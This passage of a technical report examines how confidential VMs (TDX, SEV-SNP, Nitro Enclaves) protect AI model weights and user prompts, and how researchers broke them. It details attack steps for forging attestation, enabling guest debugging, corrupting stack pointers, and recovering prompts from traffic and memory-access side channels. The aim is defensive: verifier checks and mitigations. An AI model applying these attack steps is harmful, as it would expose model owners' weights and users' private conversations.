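The guest takes no part in its migration, is not notified of it, and cannot prevent it. The decrypted weights in its memory move to the new machine too. The key server checked the first machine when it released the key, but only the migration trust domain checks the second.

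### Google's review of TDX 1.5

Google's 2025 review of the TDX module concentrated on live migration and on virtual machines nested inside a guest. It lasted five months, according to Valamehr (2026) in *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*. The team read the code by hand, ran two static analysis tools that found little, and used Google's Gemini language model to look for flaws. Unlike in an earlier review of version 1.0, the team had a TDX machine and wrote a toolkit to test attacks on it. Besides the five vulnerabilities, the review produced 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions. It did not cover the migration trust domain, which the reviewers did not consider ready, or side channels that reveal a guest's memory accesses.

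| Vulnerability | Severity | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30513 | 7.9 | Host could make a guest debuggable while importing it |
| CVE-2025-32007 | 4.4 | Malformed migration data exposed up to 8 kilobytes of the module's memory |
| CVE-2025-27572 | 4.1 | Speculative execution leaked module memory when a guest accessed processor settings |
| CVE-2025-32467 | 4.1 | Speculative execution used a pointer that the module had not initialised |
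| CVE-2025-27940 | 4.1 | Speculative execution leaked module memory when the host attached a migration trust domain |

The first flaw is a race between importing a migrated guest and setting up a new one. The destination module imports the migrated guest's fixed settings in several pieces and may pause between them to let the host handle interrupts. The module checked that debugging was off when it read that setting. During a pause, a hostile host could call the function that sets up a new guest. That function wrote the host's choice of settings, including debugging, and then failed on a later check without undoing the change. The import then resumed and finished without checking the debugging setting again.

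Debugging gave the host access to the guest's private memory and also the key to the migration data, so the host could decrypt everything the source machine sent. The altered copy had no working virtual processors, but the host did not need to run it. The host could build another copy from the decrypted data, or cancel the migration and use stolen passwords and disk keys against the original guest.

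The attack required a migratable guest and a hostile destination host, which could also be the source. A host could start a migration to itself, leave it unfinished, and keep reading the running guest's memory. Even if the model owner's key server had approved an honest guest with debugging off, the host could still have copied the weights.

Intel fixed the race by adding a state that blocks the set-up function once an import has begun. Intel (2026) lists module versions up to 1.5.20 as affected on its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors, and versions up to 2.0.12 on some Xeon 6 models. The advisory also covers a sixth flaw, found by Intel staff, that allows only denial of service.

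### Microsoft's earlier review

*Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier four-month review of TDX 1.5 that found six vulnerabilities, four of them in live migration. The team studied 29 possible lines of attack, partly with an emulator that runs the TDX module without TDX hardware.

The most serious vulnerability for a key server allowed a host to forge attestation. A guest's measurements travel with it during migration, and a migration trust domain has the key that protects them. A host could create a malicious guest and a malicious migration trust domain, export the guest, replace its measurements with those of the model owner's guest, and import it again. The TDX module would then issue a genuine report containing the false measurements. The key server would accept the report and send the weights key to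 the attacker's program.

The reviewers attribute this to circular trust. A verifier trusts the migration trust domain because of the guest's attestation data, but during migration only the migration trust domain protects that data. Intel fixed this by making the report always show the destination's migration trust domain, in an entry the attacker can no longer edit.

Two other flaws involved a feature for reattaching a migration trust domain to a running guest. One of them let a host attach a malicious migration trust domain after the guest had passed attestation. Intel removed the feature. The fourth flaw was that the TDX module accepted out-of-range values during import, which could corrupt its memory. The remaining two were unrelated to migration, although one let a host take over the whole TDX module.

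Seven of the eleven vulnerabilities in the two reviews are in code that supports migration. Both teams deliberately concentrated on new features, so this count does not show how the error rate compares with that of older code. There is stronger evidence that the import code is hard to secure: Google found a complete compromise in it after Microsoft had reviewed it and Intel had added checks. To import a guest, the module must rebuild protected state from data that passes through the host, in many steps that the host can interrupt. The flaws in both reviews come from that complexity, not from weak encryption. Neither team reviewed the code of the migration trust domain, which decides where a guest may go, so it has had less outside scrutiny than the code that moves the guest.

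### What a verifier should require

Swidowski and colleagues advise customers to check in the attestation report that migration is off until the fix for CVE-2025-30513 is fully deployed. Turning it off would not have been enough against Microsoft's forgery, because the attacker could also forge that setting. A key server therefore needs to check several things together:

- The TDX module is recent enough to include the fixes from both reviews. For Google's findings this means at least version 1.5.24 or 2.0.14, depending on the processor.
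- Debugging and migration are both off. On SEV-SNP, the guest's policy should not allow a migration agent.
- If the owner does need migration, the report names the expected migration trust domain or agent, and its policy demands at least as much of the destination as the key server demands of the first machine.
- The report contains the random number that the key server has just sent.

An owner who turns migration off can still change machines by shutting the guest down and starting it on the new one. In CVM-Store, the old guest reports its last epoch and stops, the owner removes it from the state service, and the new guest must pass attestation before it receives any keys. The guest is unavailable during the move and has to load the weights again. At the highest reading speed that Sommer and colleagues measured, a 100-gigabyte file on a local SSD would take about seven seconds to read.

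## When the host breaks the hardware protection itself

Radev's attacks, Heckler and WeSee all exploited guest software. The design allows the host to answer queries and deliver interrupts, and the guest mishandled what it received, so updating the guest could fix most of the problems. A host can also use its privileges to defeat the hardware protection, as CVE-2025-30513 allowed on TDX. Such an attack can work even if the guest's software has no bugs, and usually only the manufacturer can supply a full fix. The main reason for leaving the host out of the measurement is that the processor keeps it out of the guest, and these failures undermine that reason.

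The 2023 CacheWarp attack broke SEV-SNP's hardware protection. It let a hypervisor discard recent writes from the processor's cache, so the guest continued with old data. AMD fixed the flaw with microcode on Zen 3 (third-generation EPYC), and Zen 4 is not vulnerable. Researchers published three further attacks on SEV-SNP in 2026.

### StackWarp

A program keeps return addresses and local variables on a stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks its top. Instructions that add or remove a value also move the pointer. To save time, AMD's processors track these small movements in a separate circuit called the stack engine.

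Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026), in *StackWarp*, found an undocumented setting that turns the stack engine off. With simultaneous multithreading, two threads run on one physical core and share this setting, but the core does not synchronise a change between them correctly:

1. The hypervisor runs the guest on one thread of a core and its own code on the other.
2. While the guest executes a stack instruction, the hypervisor's thread changes the setting.
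3. The guest's instruction reads or writes memory as usual, but the stack pointer moves by the wrong amount.
4. The guest continues with a pointer that is off by a distance the host has chosen, up to 640 bytes in either direction.

The guest may then return to the wrong place in a program or read the wrong variable. The host needs control of the hypervisor and a machine with multithreading enabled. To shift the pointer, it doesn't have to change its firmware, read guest memory or run code in the guest, although two of the four demonstrations also used a program inside the guest.

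| Target | Successful attempts | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| RSA private key | 49 of 100 | Guest signs the same message twice |
| OpenSSH login with a wrong password | 7 of 10 | Password login |
| Root access through sudo | 16 of 20 | Ordinary user's program in the guest |
| Control of the kernel | 10 of 10 | Attacker's program in the guest; known kernel addresses |

The RSA attack recovers a secret that the host never reads. An RSA public key contains *N = p × q*, and anyone who finds the primes *p* and *q* can work out the private key. Many libraries speed up signing by calculating one half of the signature modulo *p* and the other modulo *q*, and then combining them. If a fault corrupts only the half for *p*, the correct signature *S* and the faulty signature *S′* still agree modulo *q*. Their difference is therefore a multiple of *q*, and the attacker calculates:

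`q = gcd(S − S′, N)`

With *p* = 3 and *q* = 11, for example, *N* is 33. If the correct signature is 20 and the faulty one is 31, they differ by 11, which is *q*.

Zhang and colleagues saw the synchronisation fault on every processor they tested, from the first Zen generation to Zen 5. Their evidence that it affects SEV-SNP guests is strongest for Zen 4, where they ran the OpenSSH and sudo attacks on a server processor. The only Zen 5 chip they list is a desktop model, which they mark as unsuitable for the full attack. The same is true of the chip in the kernel test. But AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* confirms that Zen 5 servers are affected. It lists the first two EPYC generations as unaffected, presumably because they do not support SEV-SNP.

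AMD scores the flaw at 3.2 or 4.6 out of 10, depending on the version of the scoring system. For both scores, AMD assumes no loss of confidentiality and only a limited loss of integrity. The scores seem too low for a flaw that can let an attacker recover a private key and gain root access.

AMD's fix is a microcode update, which providers can load on a running machine. An owner whose provider has not installed it can set the guest's policy to forbid multithreading. AMD has also announced a feature, shown in the attestation report, that keeps the other thread idle while a guest runs. Zhang and colleagues could not test it because standard KVM did not support it at the time. Inside the guest, a shadow stack, which keeps a protected copy of return addresses, can turn some of these attacks into crashes. It would not stop the sudo attack, which changes data, not return addresses.

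### Fabricked

AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips and connects them with a network called Infinity Fabric. The network routes each request to memory or to a device based on its address. When the machine starts, the secure processor appears to set and lock the routes to memory. The host's firmware (UEFI, the successor to the BIOS) then sets the routes to devices and sends the secure processor a request to lock them too.

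Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, in *FABRICKED*, found two faults in this arrangement. The secure processor did not check that the device routes were locked before it initialised SEV-SNP. The network also consulted the device routes first when the secure processor accessed memory, so a device route laid over part of memory could divert the secure processor's own writes. An attack works as follows:

1. Modified host firmware skips the request to lock the device routes.
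2. The hypervisor puts entries of its choice where the Reverse Map Table will be, and lays a device route over that memory.
3. The secure processor writes the table's proper initial entries. The network sends them to an address where no device answers, and they disappear.
4. Initialisation appears to succeed. The hypervisor removes the false route, and its own entries are still in memory.

The hypervisor can now change the Reverse Map Table, which is supposed to block its writes. Guest memory is still encrypted. The secure processor keeps each guest's policy and launch measurement on a page that is also encrypted, but only the table protects that page from changes.

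One way to exploit this is to turn on debugging after the guest has passed attestation. The host can't set the debugging bit directly because it doesn't have the encryption key. If it changes the ciphertext, however, the surrounding 16 bytes decrypt to effectively random values, and the debugging bit comes out on about half the time. The chance of *n* failures in a row is

`(1/2)^n`

so the host should need two attempts on average. In 1,006 tests, the researchers needed 1.97, and the whole process took about 1.6 milliseconds. The secure processor then decrypts the guest's memory for the host on request, including a model owner's weights.

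The host can also forge the launch measurement. It starts the owner's genuine image and copies its encrypted measurement. It then starts a different program and pastes in the copy before that program requests an attestation report, a forgery that worked every time.

Fabricked requires control of both the hypervisor and the host's firmware. AMD's threat model treats both as hostile, so SEV-SNP is meant to protect against this attack. A cloud provider that designs its own motherboards could easily control both. An intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor might be unable to change the firmware, because some motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

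Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) also describes a problem affecting some Zen 5 products, but it lists fixes for Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers too. It attributes the flaw to the missing lock check, which new firmware can add. The researchers could not determine whether a firmware update can also correct the priority given to device routes in the network, or whether that requires a new processor.

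### BREAKFAST

A second attack through Infinity Fabric needs control of the hypervisor but no change to the host's firmware. In *BREAKFAST*, Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde found that the hypervisor can move the addresses of several control units inside the processor. The host's cores cannot write to many of these units' registers, but the secure processor can, because it has the highest privilege on the chip. The attack therefore makes the secure processor write to them for the hypervisor, which is known as a confused deputy attack.

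1. The hypervisor starts a guest of its own and allows debugging on it.
2. It moves a control unit's address range so that it covers a page of that guest's memory.
3. It asks the secure processor to write data to the page, which is a legitimate request for a guest with debugging on.
4. The secure processor checks the address, concludes that it is ordinary memory and writes the data. The network delivers the data to the control unit.
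5. By repeating this, the hypervisor turns off the checks that SEV-SNP applies when devices access memory.
6. A device under the hypervisor's control, a graphics card in the tests, can then change the protected page that holds the victim's policy and launch measurement.

The model owner cannot prevent this by forbidding debugging, because the host uses a different guest for the first five steps.

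The results match those of Fabricked. The researchers switched on debugging in all 100,000 trials, taking an average of 2.04 attempts and 3.2 milliseconds, and their forged measurements always worked. Turning off the device checks took another 133 milliseconds, once per boot. The host can pause the victim VM during the attack and restore the original policy before resuming the VM, so a later attestation report should again show that debugging is off.

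Giersfeld and colleagues ran the full attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5 server processors. AMD (2026) assigned two CVE numbers, with scores of 8.5 and 5.9. The higher score reflects the possibility that an attacker could run code on the secure processor, which neither demonstration showed.

### A genuine report and a false one

After a StackWarp attack, the attestation report is still authentic and accurate, because the measured guest did start on the processor that signed the report and the host broke into it later. The key server correctly released the key based on that report, but the weights are exposed anyway. The same holds when a host uses Fabricked or BREAKFAST to turn on debugging after attestation.

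If the host uses either attack to forge the measurement, the report is false, but its signature still verifies because the secure processor signed it. The launch measurement matches the expected value because the host copied it from a genuine guest. The key server therefore encrypts the weights key to the host's program.

An owner can make StackWarp harder to exploit by leaving login services out of the guest. Hardening the guest does not protect against a forged report, because the owner's guest is not the one requesting the key. The key server has to rely on the platform's version numbers instead. The researchers replaced the guest's measurement but not those numbers, and old firmware should not have the signing key for a newer version. A key server that requires a patched version should therefore reject a report from a vulnerable machine, even if its measurement is forged. An attacker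 who could run code on the secure processor might be able to falsify more of the report.

### How a fix reaches the key server

A fix protects the model owner's keys only after several organisations have acted:

1. AMD releases new microcode or firmware to server manufacturers and other customers.
2. For a firmware fix, the manufacturer builds an update for its own machines.
3. The cloud provider installs the update and lets attestation reports show the new version.
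4. AMD publishes the lowest version that contains the fix.
5. The owner's key server starts to reject anything older.

If the owner misses the last step, the key server will still release the weights key to an old machine, whether the provider kept that machine or a hostile operator chose it.

| | StackWarp | Fabricked | BREAKFAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control the attacker needs | Hypervisor | Hypervisor and host firmware | Hypervisor |
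| Report to AMD | 24 March 2025 | 3 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 |
| First fix for EPYC servers | 30 June 2025 | 26 November 2025 | 26 November 2025 |
| AMD's public notice | 15 January 2026 | 14 April 2026 | 12 May 2026 |
| Minimum version for verifiers | Published 27 February 2026 | Published with the notice | Withdrawn 24 September 2026 |

AMD had microcode against StackWarp ready for all affected EPYC servers by 14 July 2025, but did not add the minimum versions for attestation to its public notice until more than seven months later. Secrecy before publication gives providers time to install a fix. Schlüter and colleagues point out that it also creates a problem peculiar to confidential computing, because cloud providers, who may be the attackers, have to learn of a flaw before their customers, who may be the victims. An owner can reduce this disadvantage by always requiring the newest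 available version, even without knowing what it fixes. The key server will then also reject some machines run by honest providers that have not yet updated them.

A key server cannot use one minimum firmware version for every processor, because a version that is safe from the Fabricked attack on one series may be far out of date on another. AMD tells verifiers to require at least version 29 of the SEV-SNP firmware on EPYC 7003 processors, 28 on the 8004 and 9004 series, and 5 on the 9005 series. For the 7003 series, AMD also tells them to check a mitigation bit.

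Verifying the BREAKFAST fix is harder. In September 2026, AMD removed the minimum versions and mitigation bits from its notice without giving a reason in the revision note. The fixes appear to come in the same firmware packages as those for Fabricked, so a fully updated machine probably has both. But AMD's notice no longer lists a value that a key server could check in the attestation report to confirm this, so the owner has to ask the provider which package its machines run.

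Cloud bulletins can help answer that question. Tenable's *CVE-2025-54510* (2026), an entry on the Fabricked flaw, links to a Google Cloud security bulletin, GCP-2026-019. But a bulletin is the provider's own account of its machines, so the key server should still check the version number in the attestation report if the report contains a suitable one.

### Attacks on the memory bus

People with physical access to a server can attack its memory directly. BadRAM gets around the Reverse Map Table by making two addresses lead to the same memory. WireTap and TEE.fail use an inexpensive device placed between the processor and its memory. AMD considers physical attacks out of scope but has released some fixes for them. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a physical attack that might let someone run code on the secure processor. AMD offers firmware updates as an extra precaution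 and identifies a platform-information bit that goes with them.

### Individual bugs or a recurring weakness

AMD's notices attribute the three attacks to separate bugs: poor access control on a processor setting, a missing check for a lock, and missing locks on some registers. AMD released fixes for its affected EPYC servers before publishing each flaw. Once a provider installs them, the known attacks should stop working, and a key server can check for two of the three fixes. This is a good reason not to conclude that SEV-SNP is permanently broken.

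This is less reassuring for an owner deciding how far to rely on SEV-SNP next year. In 2025, the RMPocalypse attack had already exploited the initialisation of the Reverse Map Table, the same step that Fabricked later corrupted. The researchers reported BREAKFAST less than two months after Fabricked, and both attacks depend on the interconnect sending the secure processor's memory requests to a device. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* argues that they belong to a new class, caused by a gap between how interconnects are designed for speed and what security requires. Two attacks from overlapping teams are limited evidence for a class, but their shared cause makes a third plausible. Giersfeld and colleagues recommend giving the secure processor lower privileges for routine requests and ensuring that the interconnect delivers requests to their intended destination. If AMD has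 only added locks, an attacker who finds another way to change a route could bring the problem back.

In February 2026, AMD (2026) listed several flaws that it and outside auditors had found in other parts of the platform, including one in a debugging interface that had a severity score of 8.7. These audits are encouraging because AMD can fix such flaws before an attacker finds them. But StackWarp's fault was already present in the first Zen processors, so SEV-SNP servers with multithreading on were vulnerable from 2021 until at least mid-2025. During that time, even the newest version number in an attestation report did not mean that a server was protected against it.

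The evidence does not show that TDX is safer overall. Zhang and colleagues ran their StackWarp search on an Intel server processor and found no comparable effect. But Schlüter and colleagues could not test Intel processors for an equivalent of the Fabricked flaw, because Intel's routing checks are proprietary and undocumented. They could investigate AMD's partly because AMD has published some of its firmware source code.

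The three research teams describe laboratory tests, not attacks on cloud customers. That is only mildly reassuring, because a guest would probably not notice if its host turned on debugging for a few milliseconds.

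## What the host can observe during inference

Even when the encryption holds, a host can learn about a guest from the ordinary work it does for it. When the guest serves a language model, the users have the most to lose, because the host can sometimes work out what they asked and what the model answered.

Content means the model's weights and the text of prompts and answers. Traffic metadata is everything about a message except its content, such as who sent it, when, and how long it was. A memory-access trace is a record of which parts of memory the guest used and in what order.

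| Information | Does encryption hide it from the host? |
|---|---|
| Content in private memory | Yes |
| Content on the network or disk | Yes, if the guest encrypts it |
| Addresses, sizes and times of messages | No |
| Which disk blocks the guest reads | No |
| Which memory pages the guest uses | No |

### What the metadata contains

TLS encrypts the text in the guest's packets, but the host still sees:

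- the network address of each client, or of the relay the client uses
- when each request arrives and how long the guest takes to start answering
- the size of every packet and the gaps between packets
- the position and size of every disk read
- the size and time of every transfer to a GPU through bounce buffers

The host can learn some things without any analysis. For example, the disk reads at startup add up to roughly the size of the weights file, which narrows down which public model the guest might be running.

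### How one streamed token gives away its length

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token (a word or part of a word) as soon as the model generates it. The ciphers that TLS normally uses preserve length:

`ciphertext length = plaintext length + constant`

Suppose a server sends each token in its own encrypted record, and the encryption and the fixed text around the token together always add 120 bytes. If the model generates " itchy", which has six characters including the space, the record is 126 bytes long. An observer who has learned the overhead by using their own account can subtract 120 to get the token's length. Some services resend the whole answer so far with each new token, in which case the token's length is the difference in size between two successive messages.

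The length of a single word reveals very little about the word. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that begins "She has a" and is missing two nouns, one of four letters and one of five. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, so almost 800,000 sentences fit.

The researchers narrowed the choice by training language models to translate sequences of lengths into text. One model predicted the first sentence, and another predicted each later sentence using the previous prediction as context. They trained both on sample answers from the target service, because assistants have recognisable styles and repeat stock phrases. The attack accurately reconstructed 29% of answers and identified the topic of 55%. Eleven of the 16 services they examined were vulnerable.

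### Guessing the topic

An observer may only want to know whether a conversation is about a certain subject. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested this at Microsoft on 28 models from major providers. They sent each model 100 differently worded questions about the legality of money laundering, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations by their packet sizes and timing.

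A classifier's precision is the share of the conversations it flags that are on the topic, and its recall is the share of on-topic conversations that it flags. McDonald and Bar Or combined the two into one score, the area under the precision-recall curve, which has a maximum of 100%. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's models.

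False positives matter more when the topic is rare. Assuming 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering, McDonald and Bar Or projected that, for 17 models, an attacker could find 20% of the target conversations without a false positive.

A single false alarm can change this projection greatly. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision is 100% at a recall of 20%, but only 10.5% at a recall of 50%. One false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated test conversations would explain the whole drop. At a recall of 20%, one false alarm would have reduced the projected precision to about 4.5%. A test of this size therefore can't distinguish a nearly perfect detector from one whose alarms are usually false. The researchers advise a conservative reading, although they think the consistency across models points to a real risk.

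The data predate the providers' responses. By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed defences, while some others had declined to do so or had not replied.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to infer more from the same kind of data. They ran ten open models on their own server and sent each one 60 prompts, 100 times each. From packet sizes, directions and timing, their classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy (guessing would give 10%). It identified a prompt's category, out of six, with 76.7% accuracy (guessing would give about 17%). When several AI agents worked together on a task, it identified the type of task, out of ten, with up to 90.7% accuracy.

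Every test conversation came from a model, category or task that the classifier had seen in training. A real observer would also encounter unfamiliar models, categories and tasks. They would also have to work out where each conversation begins and ends, which the researchers assumed the attacker could do. The results show that the traffic carries a lot of information, but they do not give a false-positive rate for real surveillance.

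### The network observer and the host

These studies assume an observer on the network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi hotspot. The host is better placed in most respects. It sees packets before the network can disturb their timing, knows which guest sent them, and can match them with the guest's disk reads, GPU transfers and memory use. A network observer close to the user may know better who the user is, since the host might see only a relay's address.

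The host's extra information can undermine defences designed to stop network observers. If a server sends five tokens at a time, an internet provider sees only the groups. But if the guest exchanges data with its GPU for every token, the host may still be able to count the tokens from traffic in the bounce buffers. None of the three studies measured accuracy from the host's position, and their figures probably understate what a host could achieve against a service without defences.

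### What it costs to hide the traffic

McDonald and Bar Or tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which was both very vulnerable and unusually hard to protect.

| Defence | Classifier's score before and after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding on each message | 97.5% to 92.9% | Extra bytes in every message |
| Five tokens per message | 98.2% to 94.8% | Text appears in bursts |
| Filler packets at random times | 98.1% to 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |
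| Equal-sized messages at a fixed rate | Not tested | Extra traffic and slower answers |

They tested padding by comparing real traffic with and without it, and simulated the other two defences on recorded traffic. Batches of five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the other models they simulated, so batching is probably a better defence than the table suggests.

McDonald and Bar Or think random padding makes the attack impractical with current methods, even though the score stays at 92.9%. Their other results give this some support, since an undefended model with a similar score had a projected precision of only 2.3% at a recall of 10%. But padding leaves the timing unchanged, and their classifiers improved as they collected more training data.

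Fixed-rate sending hides the most. Suppose a server puts one token in each message and answers every request with 1,000 messages of 300 bytes, one every 50 milliseconds, filling the unused messages with random data. All answers then look the same on the network. Each takes only 300 kilobytes, but a model that could generate 100 tokens a second now delivers only 20, and an answer longer than 1,000 tokens doesn't fit. An operator who doesn't need streaming can more simply send the whole answer at once, padded to one of a few standard sizes, but the user then has to wait for the complete answer.

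### How TDXRay traces a guest's memory

Padding network traffic has no effect on memory-access traces. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs users' prompts from such traces on Intel TDX without reading any encrypted memory or tampering with the TDX module.

The attack uses a normal host function. The TDX module lets the host temporarily block a page of the guest's private memory, which the host must do to rearrange memory or migrate the guest.

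1. The host blocks the pages it wants to watch and resumes the guest.
2. When the guest tries to use one of them, the processor stops it, and the host receives the page's address.
3. The host records the address, unblocks the page and lets the guest continue.
4. When the guest moves on to another watched page, the host blocks the earlier one again.

This produces an ordered list of pages, each 4,096 bytes long. The host can then narrow an access down to one 64-byte cache line by measuring the processor's cache. When the host tries to read a line of the guest's private memory, it doesn't learn the contents, but the attempt takes measurably longer if the guest has recently used that line, and longer still if the guest has written to it. The researchers also found a more reliable way to do this without a timer.

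Google (2023) had already listed blocking pages as a possible way to observe a TDX guest, but could not test it. SEV-SNP hosts can also trace a guest's pages by removing its permission to use them. TDXRay's cache measurements rely on features of Intel processors, although other researchers have shown cache attacks on AMD processors.

### From table look-ups to prompts

Before a model can process a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens and looks up each token's number in a table. In llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, a formula assigns each token to one of several thousand short lists. The tokenizer reads through the token's list until it reaches the right entry. In the researchers' example, the list containing "Hello" begins with "PAINT". If the host sees the guest read the entry for "PAINT", then the entry for "Hello", and then stop, it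 can conclude that the prompt probably contains "Hello".

The host first has to find the table in the guest's memory, which it does by sending its own prompts and watching which pages the guest uses. For Llama 3.2, whose 128,256 tokens occupy 2,175 pages, this took about six hours. The result stays valid until the inference program restarts. The host also needs to know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public even if the owner has fine-tuned the weights privately.

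Hornetz and colleagues then tried to recover 500 questions, observing each only once, and used another language model to clean up the output.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real prompt | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Prompts recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Prompts with similarity below 50% | 26 of 500 | 14 of 500 |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
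| US Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

The last two rows come from a separate test that used 500 invented customer profiles and skipped the clean-up step. An attempt counted as a success if the exact number appeared in the raw output. Tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama and 346 with Gemma, so a user would hardly notice.

These results are strong evidence for the setup the researchers tested, a guest with one virtual processor running a small model. A busy server that tokenizes several prompts at once would produce a more confusing trace, but the researchers report no test of one. Running the model on a GPU would not help, because the tokenizer normally stays on the CPU.

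The model's answers may be exposed in the same way, since the guest has to look up the text for each number the model generates. Hornetz and colleagues expected this leak but did not test for it. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) has since reconstructed answers from such look-ups with a cache attack, though on locally run models and not in confidential VMs. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) examines how to extract the model's weights through page tracing.

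A host can observe even more if it can single-step the guest, which means stopping it after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this to the TDX module, but *TDXploit* (Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues, 2025) got around it with an accuracy above 99.99%. Each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, which slows the guest so much that it could detect the attack. TDXRay does not need single-stepping.

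### SparSEEty and skipped weights

Speeding up inference can create a new leak. In many language models, only a small share of the neurons respond to any given token. Some serving programs save time by not reading the weights of the inactive neurons, so the weights they do read depend on the text.

Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, exploited this in a TDX guest running PowerInfer, a program that skips weights in this way:

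1. The host watches the guest load the weights from disk. It knows the layout of the file, so it can tell which weights arrive when.
2. It observes which memory pages the guest requests and uses next, and works out where each group of weights has ended up.
3. While the model runs, the host blocks the pages of a few selected neurons and records which ones the guest reads for each token.
4. On its own copy of the model, the attacker tries likely words in order until one activates the same neurons. It then moves on to the next position.

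The host could recover both prompts and answers by watching only 100 neurons in the first layer. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a text matches the original, where 1 is a perfect match. The monitoring slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%. Unlike TDXRay, the attack doesn't require the host to send prompts to the service.

The attacker needs the base model's weights. If the owner has adapted a public model with a small set of private weights (a LoRA adapter), the host can still succeed by watching 400 neurons instead of 100. A model whose base weights are secret would be much harder to attack. The method also applies only to CPU inference that skips some weights, so it does not threaten a typical GPU service. An operator can prevent the attack by reading all the weights for every token, but loses the time saved by skipping. Jo and colleagues cite a 32% reduction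 in computation from skipping weights in one model.

### Hiding the look-ups

A data-oblivious program accesses memory in a pattern that reveals nothing about its data. Hornetz and colleagues stored a tokenizer's table in an existing data-oblivious structure. Each look-up then took 53 to 369 times as long, but still only microseconds. They consider this acceptable because running the model takes much longer than tokenizing a short prompt.

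Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) disagree in *OTRO*. They built a similar defence into a widely used tokenizer and found that it made tokenization about 19 times slower. Users waited 3.1 times as long for the first token on average, and up to 5.1 times as long. Both assessments can be right, because a few extra microseconds per token hardly matter for a one-line question on a CPU but add up over a long document when a fast GPU is waiting for the tokens.

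OTRO reduces the overhead with an older method. It stores the table in a secret random order, so the host cannot identify a token from the position of its entry. The host could still tell that a token had repeated if OTRO read the same position twice. OTRO therefore keeps recently used entries in a small store, which it searches in full on every lookup. If the token is already in the store, OTRO reads an unused dummy entry from the table instead. When the dummies run out, it has to shuffle the table again, which is slow.

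Lee and colleagues avoid most of this delay because the tokenizer never changes its tables. They keep several copies, each in a different order, and reshuffle one while the others are in use. They also split long prompts into pieces, so that the GPU can process one piece while the CPU tokenizes the next.

In a TDX guest with an H100 GPU, OTRO added almost nothing to the wait for the first token with three of the four models tested, at prompt lengths typical of real services. It also protects the look-ups that turn the model's output back into text, without measurably increasing the delay between tokens. Its extra copies take up memory, and the host can still see the length of the prompt. An operator can obscure the exact length by padding prompts to a few standard lengths.

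OTRO would not stop SparSEEty, which observes the model's weights rather than its tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues suggested that a guest could also watch for a suspicious number of page faults and cache misses and stop if it detects one, but they did not test this.

### Why vendors leave this to software

Guests and hosts share a processor's caches because separate ones would be slower or more expensive, and a host must be able to block pages to manage memory. Intel therefore describes the observations behind TDXRay as "architecturally permitted". Whether these observations reveal anything depends on the program. If a guest reads the same addresses whatever the prompt contains, the host can't learn anything about the prompt from the trace. A processor can't identify which of a program's accesses depend on secrets, so the vendors leave that to the program's developers.

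New hardware could remove some of these signals. Hornetz and colleagues propose caches that separate the guest's data from the host's, and a setting that stops the host from blocking a guest's pages. TDX does not currently offer such a setting. Many guests never migrate, so they would lose little from it.

OTRO supports Intel's claim that software can fix the tokenizer. Software fixes are less convincing as a general answer. Programmers first learned to avoid secret-dependent memory accesses in cryptographic code, which is short and written by specialists. An inference server is much larger, and developers keep adding optimisations such as skipping weights. The developers of every component that handles a prompt or an answer now have to check whether its memory use or network traffic depends on the text.

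Users can't tell from outside whether a service has done this work. However, attestation can show that a guest started with an oblivious tokenizer if the measured software includes the tokenizer and the operator publishes the build.

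## The untrusted parent instance of AWS Nitro Enclaves

AWS Nitro Enclaves try to protect a program from the customer's own virtual machine. They rely on the hypervisor to do this, whereas SEV-SNP and TDX try to protect a guest from the hypervisor that runs it. An enclave is a virtual machine with its own kernel. It runs beside an ordinary EC2 virtual machine, the parent instance, which starts the enclave and carries all its traffic. Everything in the parent instance is untrusted, including its kernel. The Nitro Hypervisor, which Amazon writes and operates, keeps the two apart, measures the enclave and signs its attestation documents.

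The attacker is therefore someone who controls the parent instance, such as one of the model owner's administrators or an intruder who has broken into the owner's web server.

| Power | Confidential VM | Nitro Enclave |
|---|---|---|
| Starting and stopping it | Host stack | Parent instance |
| Carrying network and storage traffic | Host stack | Parent instance |
| Emulating devices and sending interrupts | Host stack | Nitro Hypervisor |
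| Managing its memory | Host stack, within limits | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Supplying the date | Host stack | Nitro Hypervisor |
| Signing attestation | AMD or Intel hardware, or a key from AMD | AWS |

A parent instance has fewer ways to attack an enclave than a hostile hypervisor does. It can't return false CPUID results, inject exceptions, or block memory pages to see which ones the enclave uses.

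### How an enclave starts

The Linux kernel documentation's *Nitro Enclaves* and Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves*, a series of three blog posts, describe how the parent gives up some of its own hardware:

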